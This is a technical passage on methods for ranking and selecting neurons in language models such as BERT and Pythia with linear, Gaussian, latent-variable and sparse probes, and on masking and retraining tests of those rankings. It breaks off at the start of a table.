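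A linear model with only the L1 penalty is a lasso, and one with only the L2 penalty is ridge regression. The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie proposed in 2005, uses both penalties.

| | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net (LCA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron that doesn't help | Weight of zero | Small weight | Weight of zero |
| Two near-copies that need a combined weight of 1.0 | Close to 1.0 and 0 | About 0.5 each | About 0.5 each, if $\lambda_2$ is large enough |

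Radford and colleagues used the lasso when they found the sentiment unit. Fan and colleagues credit the ridge version to Lakretz and colleagues, who used it in 2019 to study recurrent language models. Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net because they expected a network to contain both single specialised neurons and groups of neurons that share a property.

The choice of penalty changes the ranking a lot. Fan and colleagues trained all three versions on BERT's layer-output dimensions, using one probe per part-of-speech tag and setting the penalties to 0.01. Among the top 10 to 50 neurons, LCA and the lasso overlapped by up to 64%, but ridge overlapped with other methods by at most 29%. These settings may explain why LCA resembled the lasso so closely. When $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are equal, the L1 penalty shrinks any weight with magnitude below 0.5 more strongly than the L2 penalty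 does, and most weights in a probe with hundreds of inputs are probably smaller than that.

Fan and colleagues suggest that ridge's top neurons are correlated and carry redundant information. That is hard to reconcile with another of their results, in which a new probe scored 95% when trained on ridge's top 30 neurons and 93% when trained on the lasso's.

### From weights to a ranking

To rank neurons for a single label, LCA sorts them by the absolute values of their weights for that label. It uses absolute values because a neuron can signal a label with a negative activation. For example, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad describe a neuron at position 651 of layer 2 in XLNet whose activation is negative on people's names. One neuron can also signal two labels. In the translation model that Dalvi and colleagues studied, neuron 1902 has a large positive activation on third-person present verbs such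 as *supports* and a large negative activation on past-tense verbs such as *misappropriated*.

The drawback is that a neuron can rank highly for a label by ruling it out. A neuron that fires only on verbs is good evidence that a word isn't a noun, so it may get a large negative weight for "noun" and appear near the top of the noun ranking.

A property such as part of speech has many labels, so LCA also needs a way to merge their rankings. Dalvi and colleagues use each label's weight mass, which is the sum of the absolute weights that all the neurons have for it:

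1. Start with a small percentage $p$.
2. For each label, take neurons in order of absolute weight until they make up $p$ percent of the label's weight mass.
3. Combine the neurons taken for all the labels into one set.
4. Add the neurons in this set to the end of the ranking, leaving out those already in it.
5. Raise $p$ and repeat until it reaches 100.

Here is an example with four neurons and two labels, where each label's absolute weights add up to 1.

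| Neuron | Weight for noun | Weight for verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

At 50 percent, neuron 1 is enough for nouns and neuron 4 for verbs, so these two enter the ranking first. At 80 percent, nouns need neurons 1 and 2 (0.50 + 0.30) and verbs need neurons 4 and 3 (0.60 + 0.20), so neurons 2 and 3 enter next. If $p$ rises one point at a time, neuron 2 enters at 51 percent and neuron 3 at 61 percent, but neurons 1 and 4 still enter together because the top neuron for every label enters at the first step. The CCG data has 1,272 supertags, so the first step could add more than a thousand neurons in no particular order.

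Because the algorithm uses percentages, a label with small weights has as much influence on the ranking as one with large weights. Antverg and Belinkov object to giving labels equal influence, and instead rank neurons by their average absolute weight over all labels. In the example, the averages for neurons 1 to 4 are 0.30, 0.20, 0.175 and 0.325, so the order is 4, 1, 2, 3. If every verb weight were ten times larger, the weight-mass ranking would stay the same, but the average-weight ranking would become 4, 3, 1, 2, and the best noun neuron would drop to third place. Weight mass is therefore the better choice for a researcher who wants every label to have neurons near the top of the ranking.

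Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad compare their ranking, LCA, with a baseline that they describe only as selection by weight magnitude. With 80% of BERT's neurons masked, the probe scored 67.89% on part of speech using the baseline's neurons and 90.16% using LCA's. If the baseline pools the probe's weights over all labels, the difference is evidence that working label by label improves the ranking.

### Choosing the penalties

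In their 2018 study, Dalvi and colleagues set the penalties by hand. They trained probes for English part of speech with nine values of each penalty, from 0 to 1, and compared the accuracies. With no penalty, the probe scored 94.01%. An L1 penalty reduced accuracy much more than an L2 penalty of the same size. A value of 0.001 lowered it to 82.80% for L1 alone but only to 93.71% for L2 alone. When $\lambda_1$ was 0.1 or more, accuracy was 14.30% regardless of $\lambda_2$, presumably because all the weights had shrunk to nearly zero and the probe gave every word the same tag.

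Dalvi and colleagues set both penalties to $10^{-5}$, where accuracy was 93.40%, and used these values in all their experiments. They wanted penalties strong enough to pick out neurons but weak enough to preserve accuracy. Accuracy alone isn't enough to choose the penalties, because many combinations in the grid have accuracies within a point of each other but could produce different rankings.

In 2020, Durrani and colleagues called this manual choice cumbersome and error-prone, and replaced it with a score for each pair of penalties:

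$$S(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = \alpha\,(A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{bottom}}) - \beta\,(A_{\text{unregularized}} - A_{\text{current}}).$$

To calculate $A_{\text{top}}$, Durrani and colleagues keep the top 20% of neurons, set the rest to zero and measure the trained probe's accuracy. $A_{\text{bottom}}$ is the same for the bottom 20%. The other two terms are the accuracies, using all the neurons, of a probe with no penalties and of the probe with the current penalties. The first difference raises the score when the ranking separates useful neurons from useless ones. The second lowers it when the penalties damage the probe, as a very large $\lambda_1$ does by leaving too few neurons with any weight. They set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.5 and chose the penalties with the highest score.

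With these settings, a wide gap can outweigh a substantial loss of accuracy. For example, a pair of penalties that gives 70% accuracy for the top neurons and 30% for the bottom ones, with no loss in the full probe, scores 0.5 × 40 = 20. A pair that gives 80% and 20% but lowers the full probe's accuracy by 10 points scores 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 10 = 25, so it would be chosen instead. This does not seem to have happened with BERT on part of speech, where the chosen probe had an accuracy of 96.04%.

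A more serious concern is that the search favours penalties that score well on a masking test, and the same kind of test later serves as evidence that the rankings are good. A large gap between top and bottom neurons on that test is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the penalties had been chosen another way.

The search also differs between the two papers. The pseudocode by Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad trains new probes on the top and bottom neurons, although their text describes masking, as in the 2020 paper. New probes recover much of the accuracy lost to masking, so the gap between the top and bottom neurons would be far smaller and the score could favour different penalties.

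The search is slow because each pair of penalties needs its own probe. To save time, Durrani and colleagues fixed the share of neurons at 20% while searching for the penalties, then looked for the best number of neurons. Extracting the activations and running both searches took 12 hours on average on one graphics card, ranging from 3 hours for part of speech in ELMo to 18 hours for CCG supertags in BERT. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021), which covers BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, also uses a grid search to set the penalties.

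### Finding a small set that is good enough

To find how many of the ranked neurons are needed to predict a property, Durrani and colleagues first train a probe on all the neurons and record its accuracy. They then train a new probe on only the top 1% of the ranking, then the top 2%, and so on, until the accuracy is within a threshold $\delta$ of the full probe's. They call the neurons in that last probe the minimal set.

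They used a $\delta$ of 0.5 percentage points in 2020, and Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad later used 1 point. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2 points reduced the set for part of speech in BERT from 400 neurons to 250. Each step of 1% adds about 100 neurons in BERT-base, so differences of fewer than 100 neurons mean little.

The set is minimal only in the sense that no smaller set from the top of the same ranking passed the test. If the top 400 neurons include 100 near-copies of others, a set of 300 might do just as well, but the procedure never tries dropping a neuron while keeping those ranked below it. Training a new probe at each step adjusts the weights of the remaining neurons to make up for those left out, but their order still comes from the first probe.

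### When weights mislead

LCA assumes that a neuron with a large weight is important for the property. The weight also depends on how large the neuron's activations are, which other neurons carry the same information, and which penalties the researcher chose.

**Activation scale.** Suppose two neurons separate singular from plural equally well, but one has activations ten times larger. If both contribute equally to the probe's output, the neuron with larger activations gets a tenth of the weight and ranks lower. Ridge and lasso penalties can reverse this order, because larger activations need a smaller weight for the same effect and so incur a smaller penalty. If the two neurons carry exactly the same signal, ridge gives the one with larger activations ten times the weight of the other, and the lasso gives it all the weight.

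The usual remedy is to give all neurons the same scale before training the probe. Z-score normalization replaces each activation $z$ with

$$\tilde{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A weight then measures how much a label's sum changes when the activation rises by one standard deviation, which makes weights comparable between neurons.

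This matters most when a study joins several layers. Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) found in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* that the variance of activations differs between layers, especially in the first and last. When they normalized the activations before applying LCA to BERT, the last layer also contributed substantially to the top neurons for part of speech. A claim about which layers encode a property can therefore depend on whether the researcher normalized the activations. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues recommends normalizing activations before using any method that ranks neurons with a probe.

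Normalization discards information about the size of the activations, and that size may affect what the model computes. A neuron that barely varies might have little effect on later layers, but after normalization the probe can use it as easily as any other.

Ranking neurons by probe weight can misplace correlated neurons. Suppose two neurons are exact copies whose weights must sum to 1.0, and a third neuron carries different information and needs a weight of 0.6. Ridge gives each copy 0.5, so both rank below the third neuron, although the probe relies more on the signal they share. With ten copies, each would have a weight of 0.1 and could fall far down the ranking. The lasso can give one copy a weight of 1.0 and the other zero, which puts two identical neurons at opposite ends of the ranking.

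The elastic net solves only the second of these problems. Its L2 penalty splits the weight evenly between the two copies, so neither takes all of it, but with half the weight each, both still rank below the third neuron.

Correlated neurons are common in these models. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) grouped neurons whose activations rose and fell together, or in opposition, over about 44,000 tokens, then trained probes on one random neuron from each group. This discarded 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without reducing average accuracy. The grouping allowed average correlations as weak as about 0.3, so the discarded neurons weren't necessarily copies of the ones kept. With a much stricter limit, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent layers. Joining all the layers probably adds more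 correlated neurons, since each layer's output builds on the previous one and the same position in neighbouring layers may hold similar values.

Another remedy, based on their procedure, is to group the neurons first and apply LCA to one neuron from each group, so that the signal is no longer divided among near-copies. But because that neuron is chosen at random, a high rank shows that the group is important, not that the neuron matters more than the others in it.

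How strongly neurons are correlated may also affect which penalty works best. Fan and colleagues measured how well each method's top neurons agreed with a ranking pooled from the other methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last layer of RoBERTa, ridge scored 0.51 and the lasso 0.35. In the last layer of BERT, the lasso scored slightly higher than ridge, 0.40 to 0.36. They suggest that RoBERTa's last layer has more highly correlated neurons, which ridge handles better, but they did not measure the correlations directly.

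The search can choose very different penalties for different properties. For BERT, Durrani and colleagues arrived at a $\lambda_1$ of 0.001 and a $\lambda_2$ of 0.01 for part of speech, but $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$ for CCG supertags. The L2 penalty pulls a weight toward zero more strongly than the L1 penalty does when the weight's absolute value is above 0.05 for part of speech, or above 5 for CCG supertags. The part-of-speech ranking is therefore closer to ridge and the CCG ranking closer to the lasso, so a difference between the rankings may come partly from the penalties.

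This particularly affects counts of neurons per label. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that make up the first 25% of a label's weight mass, and used the count to judge whether the label is concentrated in a few neurons or distributed across many. A stronger L1 penalty puts the weight on fewer neurons, which lowers the count even though the language model hasn't changed. Comparing labels within one probe is safer because they share penalties, but a label whose neurons have many near-copies will still look more distributed.

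A small weight is also poor evidence that a neuron lacks information. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad trained a new probe on the lowest-ranked 5% of BERT's neurons, and it still scored 93.20% on part of speech, compared with 95.92% for the top 5%. The weights don't always identify the most useful neurons either. Antverg and Belinkov found that a linear probe was more accurate on small sets of neurons chosen with a Gaussian probe, which evaluates sets directly, than on those chosen by the linear probe's own weights.

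## Choosing sets of neurons by how well they predict

Averages, overlaps and probe weights are all indirect signs that a neuron is useful. A more direct approach is to look for the set of neurons that predicts a property best as a group. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. For a set size $k$, the aim is to find

$$C^\star = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{|C| = k}\ \sum_i \log P_C(l_i \mid z_{i,C}),$$

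where $C$ is a set of $k$ neurons, $z_{i,C}$ lists their activations on word $i$, and $l_i$ is the word's label. $P_C$ is the probability from a probe that uses only those neurons. The sum runs over words outside the training data, so a set gets no credit for patterns that occur only in the training words.

### Greedy selection and its cost

An exact search for the best set of neurons is infeasible. A vector of 768 neurons contains 294,528 pairs, about 75 million triples and roughly $10^{79}$ sets of 50. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case both exactly and quickly.

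The usual shortcut is greedy selection, which adds one neuron at a time, always the one that improves the predictions most. Each candidate set needs its own probe, so choosing 50 of 768 neurons takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* by Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) gives the total as 37,893 because it counts a 51st step. In that paper's experiments on English number, retraining a probe for each candidate set took several hours on one graphics card, while methods that train a single probe took minutes or seconds.

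Greedy selection can also miss the best set. In the earlier example, one neuron carried number plus noise and another carried only the noise, so the two together identified number perfectly. If a third neuron predicts number with 80% accuracy by itself, greedy selection picks it first and never tries the perfect pair when choosing two neurons. Antverg and Belinkov point out that the method tries every individual neuron but leaves out more and more of the possible sets as the sets get larger.

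### The Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues made greedy selection practical with a probe that needs to be trained only once. Their probe models the activations that occur with each label, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the label, whereas a linear probe learns to predict labels directly from activations.

For each label $l$, the probe estimates a mean vector $\mu_l$, with one average per neuron, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_l$. The diagonal of the matrix holds each neuron's variance, and the other entries show how each pair of neurons varies together. The probability of a label is then

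$$P(l \mid z) = \frac{P(l)\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_l,\Sigma_l)}{\sum_{l'} P(l')\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_{l'},\Sigma_{l'})},$$

where $P(l)$ is how common the label is and $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of a multivariate Gaussian (normal) distribution.

If 768 activations follow a multivariate Gaussian, so does any subset of them, and the subset's mean and covariance are already part of $\mu_l$ and $\Sigma_l$. To get a probe for neurons 3 and 7, we keep entries 3 and 7 of each mean vector, and rows 3 and 7 and columns 3 and 7 of each covariance matrix. We can therefore score every possible set after fitting the Gaussians once. A linear probe would need a new fit for each set, because the best weight for neuron 3 depends on which other neurons are in the probe.

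Here is an example with two neurons, A and B, and equal numbers of present-tense and past-tense verbs. On present-tense verbs, both neurons average 0. On past-tense verbs, A averages 2 and B still averages 0. Both tenses have the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To score A alone, we delete the second row and column, which leaves a variance of 1. With averages of 0 and 2, A classifies 84% of verbs correctly. B alone is no better than guessing, because its activations have the same distribution in both tenses. Together, A and B classify 95% correctly.

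For example, suppose both neurons have an activation of 1 on a verb. That is halfway between A's two averages, so a probe that uses only A gives each tense a probability of 50%. But A and B tend to rise together, and B's high activation suggests that A is high because of their shared noise, so a probe that uses both neurons gives the present tense a probability of 99%. If no other neuron does better, greedy selection takes A first and then B.

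Because each label has its own covariance matrix, the probe can also use differences in spread. A neuron might stay close to 0 on singular words and take large positive or negative values on plural words, but average 0 on both, so its mean difference is zero. A linear probe given only this neuron can't use it, but a Gaussian probe can. Statisticians know this classifier as quadratic discriminant analysis.

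### Keeping the covariances usable

For BERT, each label's Gaussian has 296,064 parameters: 768 averages and 295,296 variances and covariances. The Irish data has only 327 feminine and 690 masculine words for training. When a label has fewer words than there are neurons, its sample covariance matrix has no inverse, and the Gaussian density requires one.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues solve this with a prior, which is a distribution over plausible means and covariances before any data comes in. They use a Gaussian–inverse-Wishart prior, for which the most probable values given the data have an exact formula. With their settings, the covariance estimate is approximately

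$$\Sigma_l \approx \frac{N S_l + \operatorname{diag}(S_l)}{N + 2d + 4},$$

where $N$ is the number of training words with the label, $d$ is the number of neurons, $S_l$ is the sample covariance matrix, and $\operatorname{diag}(S_l)$ is the same matrix with every entry off the diagonal set to zero. Adding the diagonal makes the matrix invertible.

With 768 neurons, the divisor equals $N + 1{,}540$, so the estimated variances are smaller than the variances in the data. They are 86% of the sample variances for the English past tense, which has 9,359 training words, but only 18% for the Irish feminine. A Gaussian that is too narrow leads to extreme probabilities, so this formula could make the probe overconfident when labels are rare.

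### Measuring information in bits

The greedy search fits the Gaussians on training data, chooses neurons by log-likelihood on a second set of words, and evaluates the chosen neurons on a third. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues always select 50 neurons, even if the log-likelihood starts to fall. A few confident errors can lower the log-likelihood a lot, so a neuron that improves accuracy may still reduce it.

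They report their results mainly as mutual information, which measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label:

$$\text{MI} = H(l) - H(l \mid z_C).$$

$H(l)$ is the label's entropy, the uncertainty in bits before we know the activations. Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit. $H(l \mid z_C)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know them. Its true value is unknown, but the average of the probe's loss, $-\log_2 P(l_i \mid z_{i,C})$, over new words gives an upper estimate. Subtracting this average from $H(l)$ gives a lower estimate of the mutual information.

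Dividing the mutual information by $H(l)$ gives normalized mutual information (NMI), the share of the uncertainty that the activations remove. NMI makes it easier to compare properties with different numbers of labels. In the example with two neurons, neuron A alone has an NMI of 0.49 and the pair has 0.82.

NMI has a built-in baseline, because a probe that ignores the activations scores zero at best. In Latin, the Gaussian probe was only as accurate as always guessing the most common label, and its NMI was close to zero.

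Overconfidence also lowers NMI. For example, a probe for two equally common labels might be right 90% of the time but always give its prediction a probability of 0.999. Its loss would be about 10 bits on each error and about 1 bit on average, so its NMI would be about zero. With even more extreme probabilities, the NMI would be negative.

Adding a neuron can never reduce the true mutual information, but it can reduce the estimate if the probe models the larger set badly. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore report the highest estimate from any subset of the chosen neurons. This is reasonable for a lower bound, but it means the reported curves can never fall. The uncorrected curves for grammatical case in five languages eventually fall as neurons are added.

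### When activations are not Gaussian

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that real activations are unlikely to be Gaussian. For example, in fastText, an older model with one fixed vector per word, two neurons are informative about Portuguese number, but their joint distribution is clearly not Gaussian, and the probe did not favour them. The researchers found the pair only by fitting a mixture of a Gaussian and a Cauchy distribution, which allows for more extreme values.

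How well a Gaussian fits the neurons affects both the estimate and the choice of neurons. A neuron can carry a lot of information about a label, but if a Gaussian fits it badly, adding it may not improve the probe's predictions, in which case greedy selection will not choose it. Antverg and Belinkov suggest this as one reason the Gaussian ranking works best for small sets. On larger sets, a linear probe was more accurate with the neurons ranked highest by its own weights. For some combinations of language, property and layer, the Gaussian probe was less accurate than always guessing the most common label. Where the probe did well, part of its accuracy came from memorising words.

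The Gaussian method also tends to choose neurons that other methods don't. Fan and colleagues used intersection over union to compare the top neurons from six methods for part of speech in BERT. The Gaussian method's average overlap with the others was 0.086, compared with 0.156 to 0.269 for the other five methods and 0.021 for a random choice. Greedy selection tends to leave out near-copies of neurons it has already chosen, so it should disagree with methods that rank these copies side by side, and the low overlap isn't necessarily a fault.

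### Training one probe for every set

Stańczak and colleagues wanted a probe that could score any set of neurons without assuming Gaussian activations. They train a single probe on randomly chosen sets, replacing the activations outside each set with zeros. The probe has to learn weights that work reasonably well for many sets, so greedy selection can use it without retraining. The method works for any probe that can be trained by gradient descent, and they mostly use a linear one.

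They call it a latent-variable probe because the set $C$ is part of the model but not of the data. In principle, training should maximise the probability of the correct labels summed over every possible set, but 768 neurons have $2^{768}$ sets. Stańczak and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound:

$$\sum_i \log \sum_C P_\theta(l_i, C \mid z_i) \;\geq\; \sum_i \Big( \mathbb{E}_{C \sim q}\big[\log P_\theta(l_i, C \mid z_i)\big] + H(q) \Big).$$

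Here $q$ is the distribution from which training draws sets of neurons, and $\theta$ contains the probe's weights. The expectation is high when the probe predicts well from the sets that $q$ produces, and the entropy $H(q)$ is high when $q$ produces many different sets. Without the entropy term, training could concentrate $q$ on a few sets that are easy to predict from, and the probe's performance would be a poor measure of how informative the other sets are. Stańczak and colleagues got slightly better results when they multiplied the entropy term by 0.01.

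Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw five sets of neurons from $q$.
2. For each set, replace all other activations with zero.
3. Adjust the probe's weights to improve its predictions from these inputs.
4. Adjust $q$ so that sets with good predictions become more likely.

They tried two forms of $q$. *Poisson sampling* gives each neuron $d$ a positive weight $w_d$ and includes it with probability $w_d/(1+w_d)$, independently of the others. If all the weights are 1, each of the 768 neurons has a probability of 1/2 of being included. Set sizes then average 384, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the probe is almost never trained on sets of 10 or 50.

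*Conditional Poisson sampling* first picks the size of the set, with all sizes equally likely, and then picks a set of that size with a probability proportional to the product of its neurons' weights. For example, if three neurons have weights of 2, 1 and 1, the three possible pairs have products of 2, 2 and 1, so their probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Small sets appear regularly in training, but the calculations take longer than with ordinary Poisson sampling, which Stańczak and colleagues recommend for large experiments.

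### How the probes compare

Stańczak and colleagues tested both versions on multilingual BERT with 29 combinations of language and property from six languages. They compared these with the Gaussian probe and an ordinary linear probe. They trained the linear probe on all neurons and gave it zeros for neurons outside the set being scored. For each set size, they scored 100 random sets. The table shows average NMI and accuracy.

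| Probe | NMI, 10 neurons | NMI, 50 | NMI, 250 | NMI, 768 | Accuracy, 10 neurons | Accuracy, 50 | Accuracy, 250 | Accuracy, 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 66% | 73% | 86% | 93% |
| Poisson | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 62% | 70% | 86% | 94% |
| Linear | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 51% | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −61.70 | −1067.08 | 69% | 80% | 88% | 87% |

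Conditional Poisson had higher NMI than the linear probe in at least 98% of comparisons at every size from 10 to 500 neurons. The linear probe did best only with all 768 neurons, the only case it was trained for.

The Gaussian probe is the most accurate of the four on sets of 10, 50 and 250 neurons, but its NMI is very poor on large sets because it is extremely confident in some of its wrong predictions. It fails less often than its average NMI suggests. With 50 neurons, that average is −1.20, but the probe still beat conditional Poisson in 42% of comparisons. With 10 neurons, each won half the time.

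Stańczak and colleagues blame the negative scores on neurons that don't fit the Gaussian assumption. Rare labels may have lowered the scores further, because a Gaussian fitted to very few examples could be far too narrow. Stańczak and colleagues kept labels with as few as 20 examples, whereas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues required at least 100 distinct words.

Random sets are also an artificial test, since these probes are meant to find good sets. When neurons were selected greedily for each probe, conditional Poisson and the Gaussian probe did about equally well on small sets, but conditional Poisson did much better on large ones. The main advantage of the latent-variable probe is therefore that it stays reliable as the set grows.

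Sharing one set of weights makes the probe underestimate the information in a set of neurons. On six of the 29 combinations, Stańczak and colleagues also trained a new probe for every random set. With 50 neurons, the new probes had an average NMI of 0.36, compared with 0.21 for the shared conditional Poisson probe. If the shared probe underestimates some sets more than others, greedy selection may choose the wrong neurons. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised NMI only a little, from 0.35 to 0.43 with 100 neurons.

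Later work applied the method to models other than BERT. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) used Poisson sampling and greedy selection to compare the neurons selected for different languages in three versions of BLOOM, a multilingual text generator. These versions have vectors of up to 2,048 dimensions.

### Sparse probes

The Gaussian and latent-variable probes avoid retraining. Another option is to reduce the number of candidate neurons first, so that retraining takes little compute. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this with MLP neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They turned more than 100 properties, including parts of speech and verb tenses, into yes-or-no tasks and trained *k-sparse probes*, which are linear classifiers with at most $k$ nonzero weights.

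Each layer of the largest model has 16,384 MLP neurons, so Gurnee and colleagues first kept the 1,024 with the largest mean difference. They then used one of two new selection methods.

*Adaptive thresholding* trains a probe with elastic-net penalties, keeps the neurons with the largest absolute weights, trains a new probe on those, and repeats until $k$ remain. It resembles Linguistic Correlation Analysis, but it relearns the weights after each cut, which can help with correlated neurons. If two identical neurons share a weight of 1.0 and one is cut, the next probe can give the other the full weight, but the signal is lost if both are cut in the same round.

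*Optimal sparse probing* looks for the best set of $k$ neurons and tries to prove that no other set is better. It trains a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, while tracking the lowest loss that any set of $k$ could achieve, and can stop once it finds a set with that loss. To keep the search manageable, Gurnee and colleagues considered only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference. There are still more than 536 million ways to choose 8 of them, and the search often hit its 60-second limit before finishing the proof.

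The guarantee of optimality covers only the loss on the training data, for one penalty strength, among 50 neurons already selected by mean difference. That selection would probably exclude a neuron like B in the Gaussian example, which helps only in combination with another.

Gurnee and colleagues compared optimal sparse probing with several simpler methods. After selecting neurons with each method, they trained a new logistic regression on those neurons, so that the results would reflect the choice of neurons and not the original probe. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false positives and false negatives, using the best layer for each property.

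| Selection method | F1, 1 neuron | F1, 3 neurons | F1, 8 neurons | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information, one neuron at a time | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Lasso weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

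The F-statistic compares the variance between labels with the variance within them. Like the mean difference and the mutual information in this table, it scores each neuron separately. These three methods are slightly better than lasso weights at finding the best single neuron, but the lasso does better with larger sets, probably because it accounts for overlap between neurons. The lasso reaches an F1 of 0.890 with five neurons, while the mean difference needs eight. The count of neurons a property requires therefore depends partly on the selection method.

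Still, the methods differ only slightly in performance, and the mean difference is more than 100 times faster than optimal sparse probing. The comparison favours the mean difference somewhat, since it was also used to choose the candidates for the other methods. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for testing many values of $k$, and optimal sparse probing when a guarantee is worth the extra time.

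### Reading precision and recall

F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the labelled cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Two neurons can have the same F1 even though one has low precision and the other has low recall. Suppose a text contains 100 passive verbs. One neuron fires on all 100 and on 150 other words, so its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 1. Another fires on 40 of the passive verbs and nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.4. Both have an F1 of 0.57, but the first may track something broader than passive verbs, and the second something narrower.

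Gurnee and colleagues found both patterns in the largest Pythia model. A neuron in layer 8 had high recall but low precision for passive verbs. It fired on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other past participles. A neuron in layer 9 had high precision but low recall for verbs in general. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or several other kinds.

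These scores are only clues, because low precision can also mean that a neuron responds to several unrelated things, and because the scores depend on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are too rare in a random sample of other text to affect the score much.

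Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a more extreme case in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which compares MLP neurons with the features of transcoders. Transcoders are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP block using more units, each of which is rarely active. On 113 classification tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), neurons did at least as well as transcoder features in all eight comparisons.

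Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested 1,500 two-word phrases. The selected neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, which means that a neuron's activation was higher on a token with the phrase than on one without it 98.8% of the time. But the text that activated each neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the top text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. The two results for neurons are compatible because the phrases are rare. If a phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens and 1.2% of the other tokens activate the neuron more strongly, about 1,200 tokens rank above the phrase.

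A sparse probe can also predict a property well while leaving out some of the neurons that carry it. If two neurons carry the same information, a probe limited to a few neurons may include only one, because the other would add little. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the chosen neurons and repeating the search to find the others.

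## Testing whether a ranking is good

Most researchers test a ranking by measuring how well a probe predicts a linguistic property, such as tense, from the top-ranked neurons. They can't check the ranking against a right answer because nobody knows in advance which of BERT's neurons encode tense.

### Masking and retraining

Dalvi and colleagues ran this test in two ways. For *masking*, they trained a probe on all the neurons, set all but the top 10% to zero in the test data, and measured the accuracy of the same probe. For *retraining*, they trained a new probe on the top 10% alone. They also ran both tests on the lowest-ranked neurons. In the translation model, where 10% is about 200 neurons, the probe for English part of speech scored 93.5% with all the neurons. With fewer neurons, the accuracies were:

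| Neurons kept | Masking, top | Masking, bottom | Retraining, top | Retraining, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| 15% | 78.3% | 17.9% | 90.5% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 21.5% | 91.2% | 87.2% |

At 10%, the top neurons beat the bottom ones by 54 points with masking but by only 8.5 points with retraining.

Masking lowers accuracy sharply because the probe keeps the weights it learned for the full set of neurons. Suppose three neurons are exact copies, each with an activation of 1 on plural nouns and 0 on singular nouns. A probe adds their activations and predicts "plural" when the sum is above 1.5. If we mask two of the neurons, the sum never rises above 1, so the probe labels every noun singular, even though the remaining neuron distinguishes singular from plural perfectly. A new probe trained on that neuron alone would learn a threshold of 0.5 and make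 no errors.

The bottom neurons also score very low partly because the ranking method, LCA, puts neurons at the bottom when their weights in this same probe are close to zero. When only those neurons remain, the weighted sums hardly change from word to word, so the probe gives almost every word the same tag. Its accuracy of 15.8% is close to the 14.3% that Dalvi and colleagues measured when strong penalties had shrunk all the weights to nearly zero. Masking therefore shows which neurons this probe relies on, but not which contain the information. The retrained probe reaches 80.6%, which shows that the bottom 200 neurons contain a lot of it.

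Retraining, by contrast, can make a poor ranking look good. The new probe adjusts its weights to whatever neurons it gets, and many networks have so many correlated neurons that almost any 200 will include some useful ones. The accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because giving each word its most frequent tag scored 91.6% on the same task, slightly more than the retrained probe scored with the top 20% of neurons.

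Still, retraining can show a large difference between high-ranked and low-ranked neurons. For German part of speech in the language model, new probes scored 87.2% when trained on the top 10% of neurons and 41.7% when trained on the bottom 10%.

Both tests change only what the probe receives, not what happens inside the language model, so neither shows whether the model uses the neurons.

Durrani and colleagues added a random set of neurons to the masking test. They kept 20% of BERT's neurons, about 2,000, and measured the probe's accuracy on four kinds of tags.

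| Neurons kept | Part of speech | Semantic tags | Chunks | CCG supertags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
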